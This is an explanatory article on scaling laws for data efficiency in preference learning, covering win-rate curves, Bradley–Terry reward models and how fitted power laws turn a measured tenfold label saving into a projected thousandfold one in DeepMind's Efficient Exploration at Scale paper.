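# Scaling laws for data efficiency in preference learning: fitting win-rate curves and projecting gains from small experiments

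## What is a win-rate curve, and what does it mean to need fewer labels?

Preference learning trains a language model on judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers use it late in training, once the model can write fluent text, to bring its answers closer to what people want. Collecting the judgments takes time and money, so researchers compare training methods partly by their data efficiency, meaning how good a model each method produces from a given number of judgments. They usually show data efficiency with a win-rate curve, which tracks how often a judge prefers the trained model's answers to those of a fixed opponent as the number of training judgments increases.

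### From choices to a tuned model

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater prefers. For example, a rater might read two summaries of a forum post and pick the better one. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but the developers who used it still reduced each rating to a plain choice before training. Labels are always relative, so when both answers are wrong, the rater still picks the less wrong one. Much of the appeal of preference labels is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

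Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses these labels to improve a model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, applied it to summaries of Reddit posts in 2020, and its steps are still standard. The researchers started with a model that had learned to imitate human-written summaries. They sampled several summaries of each post and sent pairs of them to hired raters, eventually releasing 64,832 comparisons. Next they fitted a reward model, which is a language model with an extra output that gives each summary a single number, its reward. They adjusted it until the rewards predicted the raters' choices. Last, they tuned the summarizing model itself, called the policy because it can be seen as a rule for producing answers. The policy wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring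 summaries more likely.

In that last step, the reward model takes the place of the raters. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a plain-language account of the same work, describes the reward model as only a proxy for human preferences. As the researchers optimized policies harder against it, raters at first liked the summaries more, then less. Training therefore also penalizes the policy for drifting too far from the starting model.

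To get from rewards to choices, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula older than language models by decades. If *d* is the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Some values:

| Reward gap *d* | Probability of preferring A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 |
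| 4.6 | 0.99 |

The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards. As Lambert points out, adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, so a reward has no meaning by itself. The table also shows that the formula flattens near the top. Increasing the gap from 1.1 to 2.2 adds 15 percentage points, while increasing it from 2.2 to 4.6 adds only 9, even though that step is more than twice as large.

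Fitting the reward model uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from the raters' choices. Each label has a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's actual choice. For example, if the model assigned A a probability of 0.90, the penalty is about 0.11 when the rater chose A and 2.3 when the rater chose B. Training adjusts the rewards to make the average penalty over all labels as small as possible.

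### Scoring a policy by its win rate

The win rate is the average probability that a judge prefers the tuned model's answer to the answer of a fixed opponent, the baseline policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, measured it on 1,000 prompts held out from training. The tuned model and the baseline policy each answered every prompt, the judge gave a probability for each pair of answers, and the win rate was the average of those probabilities. A value of 0.5 means parity. The baseline policy was the model before any RLHF, so the win rate starts at exactly 0.5 and rises if training improves the model.

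The judge can be a person or a machine. Stiennon and colleagues used human raters, who compared model outputs with summaries written by the original Reddit posters instead of with a baseline policy's outputs. The raters preferred a small RLHF model's summaries to the posters' 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only by imitation. Asghari and colleagues used a preference simulator, a large reward model trained on real human choices, to provide both the training labels and the final judgments.

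A general-purpose language model can also do the judging. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) used one and checked it against two of the paper's authors. On helpfulness, the model agreed with one author 72% of the time and with the other 76%, while the two authors agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the authors agreed with each other only 60% of the time, less often than either agreed with the model. These results are mildly reassuring about the model, but each figure is based on just 50 comparisons and could easily be off by ten points.

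In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that win rate is the only way to evaluate a language model that is grounded in the preference data alone. This data consists of prompts, pairs of answers from two chosen sources, and labels. Their proof places two conditions on any score based only on this data.

One condition, preference-consistency, applies to the simplest possible test, which has a single prompt, one answer from the model and one from the opponent. In that test, the score must rise whenever the probability of preferring the model's answer rises. The other condition, prevalence-consistency, requires each such case to count in proportion to how often it occurs. If 70% of the prompts are coding questions and 30% ask for poems, the overall score must be 0.7 times the coding score plus 0.3 times the poetry score. The different answers that the model and the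 opponent give must be weighted in the same way. Any real test is a mixture of these simplest cases, so the only kind of score that meets both conditions is an average of preference probabilities, weighted by how often each case occurs. A reward model's accuracy on a stored set of answer pairs, for instance, fails the second condition, because the model being tested might rarely write the answers in that set.

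The proof leaves one thing open. Before averaging, one may stretch the probabilities with any function that keeps them in order, and the choice of function can change which model comes out ahead. Imagine a model whose answers the judge prefers with probability 0.75 on every prompt, and another with 0.99 on half the prompts and 0.51 on the rest. Both have a win rate of 0.75. Now convert each probability back into a Bradley–Terry reward gap before averaging: the steady model scores 1.1 and the erratic one 2.3. Average reward, a common alternative to win rate, amounts to this stretched version if the Bradley–Terry model holds. (The proof itself does not need it to hold.)

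So the plain win rate is a natural choice of scale, though other scales would satisfy the same conditions. Someone still has to choose the prompts, the opponent and the judge, which the argument takes as given. The argument also doesn't show that people's preferences are the right target, so a developer who cares about factual accuracy for its own sake needs a separate test for it.

### Learning curves and the distance between them

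A learning curve shows performance as a function of the number of labels used, and a win-rate curve is a learning curve that measures performance by win rate. To draw one, researchers train a policy with a given method, test it at several label counts and connect the points. For example, *AERO* (2026) proposes choosing comparisons by how much an ensemble of models disagrees about them, and plots the policy's win rate against the initial model as a function of the total number of judge queries so far.

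How one draws the horizontal axis turns out to matter a good deal. Here are two invented methods:

| Labels | Win rate, old method | Win rate, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 100,000 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

On a linear axis ten centimetres wide, the mark for 1,000 labels is a millimetre from the left edge and the mark for 10,000 is one centimetre in, so the last tenfold increase takes up the remaining nine centimetres. Both curves rise steeply at the left and then seem to level off, one a bit higher than the other. On a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width, they become straight lines that diverge, because the old method gains 0.05 with each tenfold increase in labels and the new one gains 0.10. Asghari and colleagues complain that papers on new RLHF methods often use linear axes and so hide this kind of difference.

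One can read the gap between two curves in two directions. Vertically, at 100,000 labels, the new method is ahead by 0.10. Horizontally, at a win rate of 0.70, the old method needs 100,000 labels and the new one needs 10,000. The horizontal reading gives the data-efficiency multiplier:

multiplier at a given win rate = labels the comparison method needs / labels the new method needs.

Here it is 10. The comparison method is the other training method, labeled "old method" in the table, and it has its own curve. It is easy to confuse with the baseline policy, which is the opponent every tuned model is tested against.

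The multiplier depends on the win rate at which it is measured. At a win rate of 0.65, the old method needs 10,000 labels and the new one needs about 3,200, based on the straight line between its first two points, so the multiplier is about 3. At 0.80, the new method needs 100,000 labels, but the old method has never reached that win rate. Extending the old method's straight line to 0.80 gives 10 million labels and a multiplier of 100, but nobody has trained it on that many labels, and the line cannot stay straight forever because no win rate exceeds 1. A modest lead in win rate can produce a very large multiplier because the flatter the old method's curve is, the more labels it needs to close a small gap.

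Real win-rate curves can fall before they rise. Banerjee and colleagues tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on increasing numbers of human-labelled summaries. Its win rate against reference summaries started at 0.41, fell to 0.20 after 230 labels, and took about 6,000 labels to return to its starting level. On such a curve, the same win rate occurs at two different label counts, so a multiplier makes sense only on the rising part.

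The best-known multiplier comes from Asghari and colleagues. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their new method reached the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000, a more than tenfold gain. By extending the curves, they projected a 1,000-fold gain at a million labels.

Offline RLHF, their comparison method, gathers every label on answers from the starting model, then fits the reward model, then tunes the policy. Online RLHF alternates between these steps. The current policy answers a small batch of prompts (64 in this case), the judge chooses between the answers, and both the reward model and the policy are updated slightly before the next batch. The labels therefore continue to cover the policy's current answers as it improves, whereas an offline reward model has to score answers unlike any it saw labels for. Stiennon and colleagues used an intermediate method, alternating large batches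 of labelling with retraining, and called it "offline", so readers can't tell from that word alone which baseline a new method was compared with.

### What a label costs

Needing fewer labels matters because labels cost money. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label in 2026 at about a dollar or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt. Banerjee and colleagues use $1.30, the crowdworker bill of an earlier project divided by the number of examples it produced. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large data-collection effort for reward models, gives a lower range of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. The estimates differ widely, partly because the work varies. A pair in the Skywork project took anywhere from 10 seconds to 5 minutes. For ordinary chat answers, *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) records an average of just under a minute per judgment, excluding pauses.

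At $1.30 and 57 seconds apiece, 200,000 labels come to $260,000 and more than 3,000 hours of reading. Needing a tenth as many labels would cut that to $26,000 and about 320 hours. At the Skywork team's pace of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, collecting 200,000 labels would also take well over a year. By then the model that wrote the answers would be out of date, and labels work best on answers from the model being trained or a closely related one.

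Computing often costs less than labeling. In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), light fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a processor that rented for $1.75, while a single human annotation cost $0.50 to $1.00. Full RLHF takes much more computing. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 processor-days for their larger model. Some label-saving methods also use extra computing, which a multiplier leaves out because it counts only labels. For example, the online algorithms of Asghari and colleagues generate sixteen answers to a prompt for every pair they send to the judge.

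A language model can do the labelling for less money, at a cent or two per example in the experiments of Banerjee and colleagues. In their tests, machine labels gave better results than human labels at every budget up to $1,000, but the gains from buying more of them soon levelled off. At $13,000, human labels gave better results on helpfulness for two of the three models, but on summarization for none. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while machine labels are consistent but biased. The leading AI companies still buy human labels, at about $500,000 for a small contract, and regard them as a competitive advantage.

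## What was measured, and what was projected, in the 1,000-fold claim?

Asghari and colleagues project that their best method would perform as well with a million labels as offline RLHF would with a billion. They trained no model on either amount. They had 200,000 training prompts, collected one label per prompt, and measured a more than 10-fold gain in data efficiency within that range. The 1,000-fold figure comes from fitting a curve to each method's results and extending both curves, the offline RLHF curve much further.

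### The models, the judge and the prompts

Every run started from the same model, a version of Google's Gemma with about nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Google had pretrained it on a large body of text and fine-tuned it on example answers. A frozen copy was the baseline policy.

The researchers used a preference simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, instead of human raters. The simulator turns the rewards of two answers into a Bradley–Terry probability and draws the label at random with that probability. If answer A has a 0.7 probability of being preferred, the simulator still labels B as preferred three times in ten, so the training labels are noisy, as human labels are. The final win rates don't use this random draw, so it adds no noise to them.

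The simulator and the policy differ in size by design. People may choose in ways too complicated for a nine-billion-parameter model to capture, and the researchers wanted the simulated choices to have the same property. They argue that this makes the results more likely to carry over to real raters.

The prompts came from an internal collection that Google uses for late-stage training, and cover writing, coding, summarization, mathematics, science and many other subjects. There were 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and another 1,000 for measuring the reported win rates. Keeping the last two sets separate is good practice, because if a team uses the same prompts to pick the best of many models and to score it, the score will be inflated.

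During training, the models picked each token (a word or a piece of one) at random from the five most likely, so two answers to the same prompt usually differed. During testing, they always picked the most likely token, so each model had only one possible answer to each prompt.

### Four ways to use the labels

The researchers compared four training methods. All of them use networks of about the same size and similar rules for updating them. The main differences are in whose answers get labels and how often the policy changes:

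| Method | Answers that get labels | New policy after every |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | two random answers from the starting model | full set of labels |
| Periodic RLHF | two random answers from the last retrained policy | 25,600 labels |
| Online RLHF | two random answers from the current policy | 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | the current policy's most informative pair | 64 labels |

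In offline RLHF, policy training starts only after all the labels are collected and the reward model is trained. The policy generates two answers to a prompt, and the reward model estimates the probability *p* that the first would beat the second. The update then weights the first answer by *p* − ½ and the second by ½ − *p*, where a positive weight makes an answer more likely and a negative weight makes it less likely. If the first answer has a 90% chance of winning, the weights are +0.4 and −0.4.

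As in other versions of RLHF, a penalty discourages the policy from drifting, but here drift is measured from a running average of the policy's recent parameters instead of from the starting model. The policy can therefore move far from the starting model, as long as it does so gradually.

Offline training stores a copy of the policy every 160 updates and keeps the one with the highest win rate on the 1,000 prompts reserved for choosing settings. A full run has 3,125 batches of 64, which gives about 20 copies and 20,000 extra judgments from the simulator, none of which appear in the label count. These judgments help offline training, which is the comparison method, so they don't inflate the multiplier. The researchers used the same prompts to choose settings for the other methods. But a team working with human raters would have to pay for such judgments.

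Periodic RLHF trains a new policy after every 400 batches, and that policy generates the answers for the next 400. Each retraining starts the reward model and the policy from their initial parameters and uses all the labels gathered so far. Shorter periods give better policies, but every period adds another training run from scratch, and the computation soon becomes impractical. With 400-batch periods, the first retraining comes after 25,600 labels, so periodic RLHF does not yet differ from offline RLHF at 20,000 labels, the point of the paper's best-known comparison.

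Online RLHF avoids the restarts by adjusting both models a little after each batch. The policy generates sixteen answers to each of 64 prompts, and the simulator compares two of the sixteen, picked at random. After training the reward model on these choices, the algorithm updates the policy on the labeled pair and on the highest- and lowest-reward answers of the sixteen. It then takes 64 more prompts without collecting labels, samples sixteen answers to each, and updates the policy on the best against the worst and the second-best against the second-worst, so a good part of what the policy learns comes from answers the simulator never compared.

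Online RLHF generates 32 answers for every label it uses, while offline RLHF generates four. But online RLHF needs fewer labels. With 20,000 labels, an online method generates 640,000 answers, and offline RLHF with 200,000 labels generates 800,000. So at the point where the paper's best method matches offline RLHF, its saving in labels does not come from generating more text.

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly on the choices, without a reward model. The best version they found did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than online RLHF with a reward model.

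### The affirmative nudge

Earlier online algorithms had a habit of collapsing. The win rate rose for some number of batches and then fell sharply, which the researchers call tanking. One remedy is to go back to a copy of the policy from before the fall, and another is to make each update smaller, which delays it. Both left the policy with a lower win rate than a third remedy, which the researchers call an affirmative nudge. It adds a small positive number ε to every push:

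push on an answer = *p* − ½ + ε.

The text doesn't give a value for ε. If ε were 0.05, an answer with a 70% chance of beating its opponent would get a push of +0.25 instead of +0.20, and the opponent would get −0.15 instead of −0.20. The two pushes, which always add up to zero without ε, would then add up to 0.10, so on balance the policy would become more likely to repeat the kind of answer it already gives. Two equally good answers, which would otherwise get no push, would each get +0.05.

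Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but don't explain why. Work on GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, suggests one possible reason. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) examines a policy updated many times on answers from an old, frozen copy of itself. Such a policy can push down the same low-reward answers repeatedly, and in these experiments, excessive suppression of them preceded the collapse. The nudge weakens every downward push, so it might prevent something similar. The parallel is loose, however, because online RLHF generates new answers for every batch rather than reusing a fixed set that it could keep suppressing.

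The 1,000-fold projection depends on the nudge continuing to work. A run with a million labels has 15,625 batches, five times as many as the training prompts allowed. If the nudge only delays the collapse, it could still happen in the additional batches, and a fitted curve that can only rise could not predict it.

### Choosing which pair to label

Information-directed exploration is online RLHF with a different way of choosing which two answers to compare. Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs, and the algorithm chooses the one whose outcome the reward model predicts with the least certainty, rather than one at random.

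Measuring the reward model's uncertainty requires more than one estimate of each reward. The main body of the network turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, and a small network called a head turns that list into a reward. The researchers added an ensemble of 100 heads. Each has a part with fixed random weights and a trainable part, and their outputs are added to give the reward. Training adjusts the trainable parts to fit the labels, so the heads' estimates converge for answers similar to those the simulator has already compared. For unfamiliar answers, the fixed parts still make the estimates differ. The additions increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

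Each head gives its own probability that one answer will beat the other. The algorithm computes the variance of these 100 probabilities for every pair and sends the simulator the pair with the largest. Three invented pairs show what this rule selects:

| Probabilities from the heads | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| all 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| half 0.1, half 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.16 |

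In the top row, every head gives the two answers about even odds, so the heads would learn little from a label. The bottom row has the same average, but the heads disagree about which answer is better, so a label would be evidence against half of them. An algorithm that looked only for averages near 50% could not distinguish the two cases.

In one example from the paper, the prompt gives a comment about water-rich foods and asks whether its sentiment is negative or positive. The pair of answers with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." Only the second pair gives the judge a real choice. The researchers generated this example before training on any labels, so the variance came entirely from the heads' random weights. At that stage, the rule mostly selects pairs whose answers the network represents differently.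 Once the heads have learned which kind of answer usually wins, the variance of such pairs falls and the algorithm selects others.

The policy is tuned using a separate, ordinary head, not the ensemble. That head is more elaborate than the one in the other three methods, but the researchers report that giving the others a similar head did not improve them. The comparison between online RLHF and information-directed exploration is therefore a fairly clean test of choosing the pair well. The comparison between offline and online RLHF is much less clean because the freshness of the answers, the nudge and the selection of pairs for updating the policy all change at once, so their effects can't be separated.

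The team had already tested the use of uncertainty to choose comparisons in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), where they fitted a reward model but left the policy unchanged. Other groups have examined whether such selection beats random choice. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), for example, tests this without a separate reward model.

### The measured gain

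Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. Periodic and online RLHF also did better than offline RLHF, but by less.

The offline curve ends at 200,000 labels. Information-directed exploration went on to reach higher win rates, but calculating a multiplier for those requires extending the offline curve. If the gain grows with the number of labels, as the researchers expect, a tenfold gain is close to the largest the experiment could have measured.

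The researchers print two policies' answers to a multiple-choice question about how far a person walked at 10 km/h, given that they would have covered 20 km more at 14 km/h. The offline policy set up the right equation but made a mistake subtracting fractions, got 33.33 km and answered that none of the options was correct. The policy from information-directed exploration calculated that the walk took five hours and gave the right answer, 50 km. The researchers chose a simple and extreme example, so it shows what kind of improvement is possible but not how often it happens.

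The text reports no error bars or repeated runs for the figure of 10, but we can estimate part of the uncertainty. If the simulator's probabilities vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.3, their average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.01. If the offline curve also gains 0.05 with every tenfold increase in labels, like the old method in the earlier invented example, an error of 0.01 in the win rate changes the matching number of labels by a factor of 1.6. A true gain of 10 could then be measured as 6 or 16. Testing both methods on the same prompts should cancel some of this error. But two training runs with the same settings can also end at different win rates by chance, and only repeated runs would show by how much.

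None of this is likely to make a tenfold gain disappear. A weak comparison method could matter more. The researchers developed all four methods by trial and error, and they don't report how much effort went into each. If they tuned offline RLHF less thoroughly than their own method, part of the gain comes from the difference in tuning.

Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because the prompts and the simulator are internal to Google and the text omits the learning rates, the strength of the drift penalty and the size of the nudge. Asghari and colleagues say openly that their intention is "not to provide sufficient detail to reproduce our results". Another team could build something similar from the description, but if they found a smaller gain, nobody would know whether the method or the missing details were responsible.

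The measured result is still strong. According to the researchers' own survey, earlier work on choosing comparisons reported gains of 2 to 5 times, on a much narrower range of prompts.

### The projected gain

To get from 10 to 1,000, the researchers fitted a formula with two adjustable numbers to each method's win rates. In this formula, the win rate rises toward 1 more and more slowly. They then extended the curve for information-directed exploration to a million labels and found that the extended offline curve reached the same win rate at about a billion labels, or 1,000 times as many.

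The two extensions are very unequal:

| Method | Most labels available in training | Labels in the projection | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-directed exploration | 200,000 | 1 million | 5 times |
| Offline RLHF | 200,000 | 1 billion | 5,000 times |

On a logarithmic axis, the extension for information-directed exploration covers 0.7 of a tenfold step and the offline extension covers 3.7 steps, while the whole distance from 2,000 labels to 200,000 is two steps. The 1,000-fold figure for the new method therefore depends mostly on how the offline method would behave with far more labels than anyone has given it.

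The shorter extension would be fairly easy to check, since simulated labels require only computing time. A run with a million labels, five times as long as the 200,000 prompts allowed, would show whether information-directed exploration reaches the predicted win rate. It would not confirm the multiplier, because the billion offline labels would still be hypothetical.

It is also unclear what a billion offline labels would consist of. Every prompt in the experiment is unique and gets one label, so reaching a billion would take either a billion different prompts or 5,000 labels for each existing one. These two kinds of data could have different effects, but the formula depends only on the number of labels and can't distinguish them. In both cases, all the labels would concern answers from the starting model. If a reward model can learn only a limited amount from comparisons of those answers,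 the offline curve will level off before it reaches the required win rate. No number of labels would then be enough, and the figure of 1,000 would be too low. The figure would be too high if offline RLHF improves faster than the fitted curve predicts.

The researchers base their case for a growing gain partly on the shape of the curves on a logarithmic axis. They describe efficient exploration as shifting the scaling law, the rule that relates performance to the amount of data. They also argue that it helps to label fresh answers as the policy changes, because offline labels cover only answers collected at the start. They cite a 2024 study by Hou and colleagues, which found that current RLHF methods gained little even from large increases in preference data.

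In *Exploration at Scale*, an undated talk abstract, Van Roy, the paper's last-named author, gives a broader reason for optimism. Language models learn from trillions of bytes of text, yet as little as a hundred thousand bits of human feedback greatly improves their behavior. Developers have gathered that feedback without sophisticated exploration, so choosing it better might improve behavior far more. A preference label carries at most one bit, so a hundred thousand bits would require at least a hundred thousand labels, about half the number in the largest runs here.

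These arguments make it plausible that the gain keeps growing beyond 200,000 labels, but they don't establish how fast, and the size of the projected gain depends on that rate. The text does not give the fitted values for either curve, so readers cannot recompute the 1,000 from it. It also gives no uncertainty range for the figure. The existing data would be enough to fit the curves without the largest label counts and check how well they predict the results there, but the text does not describe this simple test.

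Asghari and colleagues mostly word the claim carefully. They write that they "expect" the result at a million labels, and in their conclusion they call the 1,000-fold gain a potential one. The abstract is less careful, because right after the 1,000-fold figure it describes the findings as the first "to demonstrate that such large improvements are possible". The experiment demonstrated a gain of more than 10-fold, and the 1,000-fold figure is a forecast.

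A newsletter review of the paper, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, also separates what was measured from what was projected. Its author, Benjamin Marie according to Reletter's *The Salt*, finds the local claim "most solid": in this simulator, online training with uncertainty-guided choices saves a lot of labels. Marie points out that the 1,000-fold figure is "not measured directly" and that everything depends on a single simulator. Marie considers the paper good evidence that RLHF wastes labels through poor exploration and infrequent updates, but weaker evidence that the same scaling law would hold with real annotators, other mixtures of prompts or stronger starting models. The doubt about stronger models has some force by now, since the versions of Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro used here date from 2024.

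Some evidence suggests that the approach is useful outside the simulator. According to Benjamin Van Roy's Stanford University profile, he founded the DeepMind team behind the paper, and Google products use the team's technology to adapt language models to human feedback. The profile doesn't specify which algorithms the products use or how many labels they save.

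## How is the curve fitted and turned into a multiplier?

Asghari and colleagues fitted the same formula to offline RLHF and to information-directed exploration. After *n* labels, the win rate is

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b).

Only *a* and *b* differ between the two methods. The number *a* is the label count at which the curve crosses parity, because when *n* equals *a* the term in brackets is 1 and the win rate is 0.5. The exponent *b* controls how fast the policy improves from there, which is easier to see in the shortfall, one minus the win rate:

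shortfall = 0.5 (a/n)^b.

Every tenfold increase in labels multiplies the shortfall by 10^(−b). If *b* is 0.1, that factor is about 0.79, so ten times as many labels remove about a fifth of the remaining shortfall. A win rate of 0.70 would rise to 0.76 with ten times as many labels and to 0.81 with a hundred times as many.

This kind of formula is an inverse power law, which Mohr and van Rijn (2022) describe in their survey, *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, as by far the most prominent formula for learning curves. The version they present has a third adjustable number, the level that the curve approaches with unlimited data. Asghari and colleagues fix that level, the ceiling, at a win rate of 1, so in their formula any method comes arbitrarily close to winning every comparison, given enough labels. Fixing the 0.5 doesn't restrict the curve, because changing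 *a* can make the shortfall at any given label count as large or small as the data require. The 0.5 just makes *a* easier to interpret.

The survey excludes methods that choose their own training examples, because its definition of a learning curve assumes random draws from a single source. Offline RLHF roughly meets that assumption, but information-directed exploration violates it by picking which pairs to label and by continually changing the policy that writes the answers. Past experience with power laws is therefore a better guide to the offline curve than to the new method's curve. This is somewhat reassuring, because the projection extends the offline curve much further.

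The formula breaks down well below *a*. With *a* = 360 and *b* = 0.12, it gives a win rate of 0.34 at 36 labels and slightly below zero at one label, which is impossible. A real policy starts at exactly 0.5 with no labels. The fit therefore has to use only points above some minimum number of labels. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) applied a similar cutoff in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They fitted power laws to the loss (prediction error) of language models against training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), using only points above a minimum amount of compute.

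### Estimating *a* and *b*

Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line:

log(shortfall) = log 0.5 + b log a − b log n.

Plotted against the number of labels on logarithmic axes, the shortfall is a straight line with slope −*b* that passes through 0.5 at *n* = *a*. Two points determine the line, but measurements are noisy, so three or more points usually don't all fall on one line. The usual solution is least squares, which chooses the *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

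One still has to decide which misses to square, those in the win rate or those in the logarithm of the shortfall. Here are three invented measurements and the best curve under each choice:

| Labels | Measured win rate | Curve fitted to log shortfalls | Curve fitted to win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.600 | 0.593 | 0.596 |
| 20,000 | 0.680 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| 200,000 | 0.770 | 0.766 | 0.763 |

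The two curves have exponents of 0.120 and 0.116 and never differ by more than 0.003 here, which is too little to see on a plot. But extrapolating to a win rate of 0.90 gives about 240 million labels with the first curve and about 340 million with the second. The projection therefore changes by more than 40% because of a choice that many papers wouldn't mention.

The curves differ because fitting in logarithms gives more weight to points with a small shortfall. A win-rate error of 0.01 is 2.5% of a 0.40 shortfall but 5% of a 0.20 shortfall, so after squaring it counts four times as much at the smaller shortfall. The logarithmic fit therefore stays closer to the last measurement, which makes the curve steeper in this example.

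Fitting win rates directly makes sense if the typical error in a win rate is the same at every label count, and fitting log shortfalls makes sense if the error shrinks in proportion to the shortfall. The actual noise is probably between these two cases. A win rate *w* averaged over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of at most √(w(1 − w)/1000), and as *w* approaches 1 that limit shrinks roughly with the square root of the shortfall. Mohr and van Rijn similarly describe the usual noise model as bell-shaped errors whose size may vary along the curve. A careful fit would weight each point by its standard error, which is easy to calculate from the 1,000 probabilities behind it.

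To keep a single bad run from distorting the curve, *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) fits logarithms using the Huber loss, which squares small misses but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. It also starts the search for the best fit from many random values, because formulas with more adjustable numbers than a straight line can have several sets of values that fit better than any nearby set.

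The spacing of the points also affects the fit. A team that tests its policy every 10,000 labels up to 200,000 will have eleven measurements from 100,000 upward and only one below 20,000. More than half the points then fall within a single doubling, a short stretch of a logarithmic axis that gives little information about the slope. Testing at 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and so on would be a better use of the same effort because it spaces the points evenly on that axis. Asghari and colleagues report neither their fitting method nor which points they fitted, so the effect of these choices on their curves is unknown.

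### From two curves to one multiplier

Let the subscript 0 mark the comparison method and 1 the new method. Suppose the new method has used *n* labels, and the comparison method needs *m* labels to reach the same win rate. Equal win rates mean equal shortfalls, so

(m/a₀)^b₀ = (n/a₁)^b₁.

Raising both sides to the power 1/b₀ and writing *r* for the ratio of the exponents, b₁/b₀, gives

m = a₀ (n/a₁)^r.

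The data-efficiency multiplier is *m* divided by *n*:

G(n) = (a₀/a₁^r) n^(r−1).

If the exponents are equal, *r* is 1 and the last factor disappears, so the gain is a₀/a₁ at every label count. On logarithmic axes, the two shortfall lines are parallel. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) derives the same result for the loss of models trained on ordinary text. Its three training recipes had fitted exponents between 0.23 and 0.24, so it predicts that their differences in data efficiency will persist at any amount of text.

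If *r* is greater than 1, each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies the gain by 10^(r−1), so the gain grows without limit. If *r* is less than 1, the gain shrinks, and the new method eventually needs more labels than the old one.

It would be good to check which of these cases holds before extending the curve. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) did this for changes to language model architecture in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They calculated each multiplier by interpolating between models they had trained, then plotted it against compute. A flat line meant a constant gain, and a rising line meant a better exponent. The multiplier for their best variant, which adds layers partway through training, rose from 1.30 to 1.55 over a hundredfold increase in compute. They used fitted curves to project a larger gain only after taking these measurements.

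The horizontal axis can count different things in such plots, which matters when comparing them. In the formula above, *n* is the number of labels the new method uses, while Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function of the old method's budget. The 1,000-fold gain appears at a million labels on Asghari and colleagues' axis, but would appear at a billion if the axis showed the old method's budget.

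The multiplier can also be calculated from a single fitted curve. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) fits a power law to one reference method, then uses it to calculate how much data that method would need to match each new method's measured loss. This avoids fitting a curve to the new method, but it works only where the new method has results. Asghari and colleagues needed both curves because they wanted to estimate the gain at a million labels, where neither method had results.

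The multiplier depends on the assumptions of the comparison curve, whether one fits one curve or two. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) shows a simple way to test this by fitting four formulas to the same 20 baseline runs and recomputing its data-efficiency ratio under each. The ratios differ, but generally by less as the amount of data grows. Gundlach and colleagues note that the gain may be undefined if the old method levels off below the target. Setting the curve's ceiling to 1 assumes that this never happens, so the formula for G(n) always returns a finite number.

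### What the published figures imply

Asghari and colleagues don't report *a* or *b* for either method, but two values of the gain are enough to find *r*. If the gain is 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million, the labels increase 50-fold and the gain 100-fold, so 50^(r−1) = 100. This gives r − 1 = ln 100 / ln 50, or about 1.18, so the exponent for information-directed exploration would be about 2.2 times the exponent for offline RLHF.

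The remaining gains follow from the formula. The rows for 20,000 and a million labels are the paper's rounded figures, and the others are arithmetic based on them:

| Labels, new method | Gain | Labels offline RLHF would need |
|---|---|---|
| 2,800 | 1 | 2,800 |
| 20,000 | 10 | 200,000 |
| 200,000 | 150 | 30 million |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 10 million | 15,000 | 150 billion |

By this arithmetic, the gain is already about 150 at the end of the new method's measured range, but this too is a projection.

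Below 2,800 labels, the formula puts offline RLHF ahead, but this is probably an artefact. Both methods start from the same policy, so their true curves meet at zero labels, and the formula is unreliable near the start. The apparent lead isn't evidence that offline RLHF would be better with 1,000 labels.

Asghari and colleagues also plot the projected gain as a curve, calculated from their two fits. On logarithmic axes, any gain curve from this formula is a straight line with slope r − 1, so the plotted curve can be used to check the projected 150-fold gain at 200,000 labels. The two may not match exactly, because the tenfold gain at 20,000 labels is a measurement and fitted curves can pass a little above or below the measured win rates.

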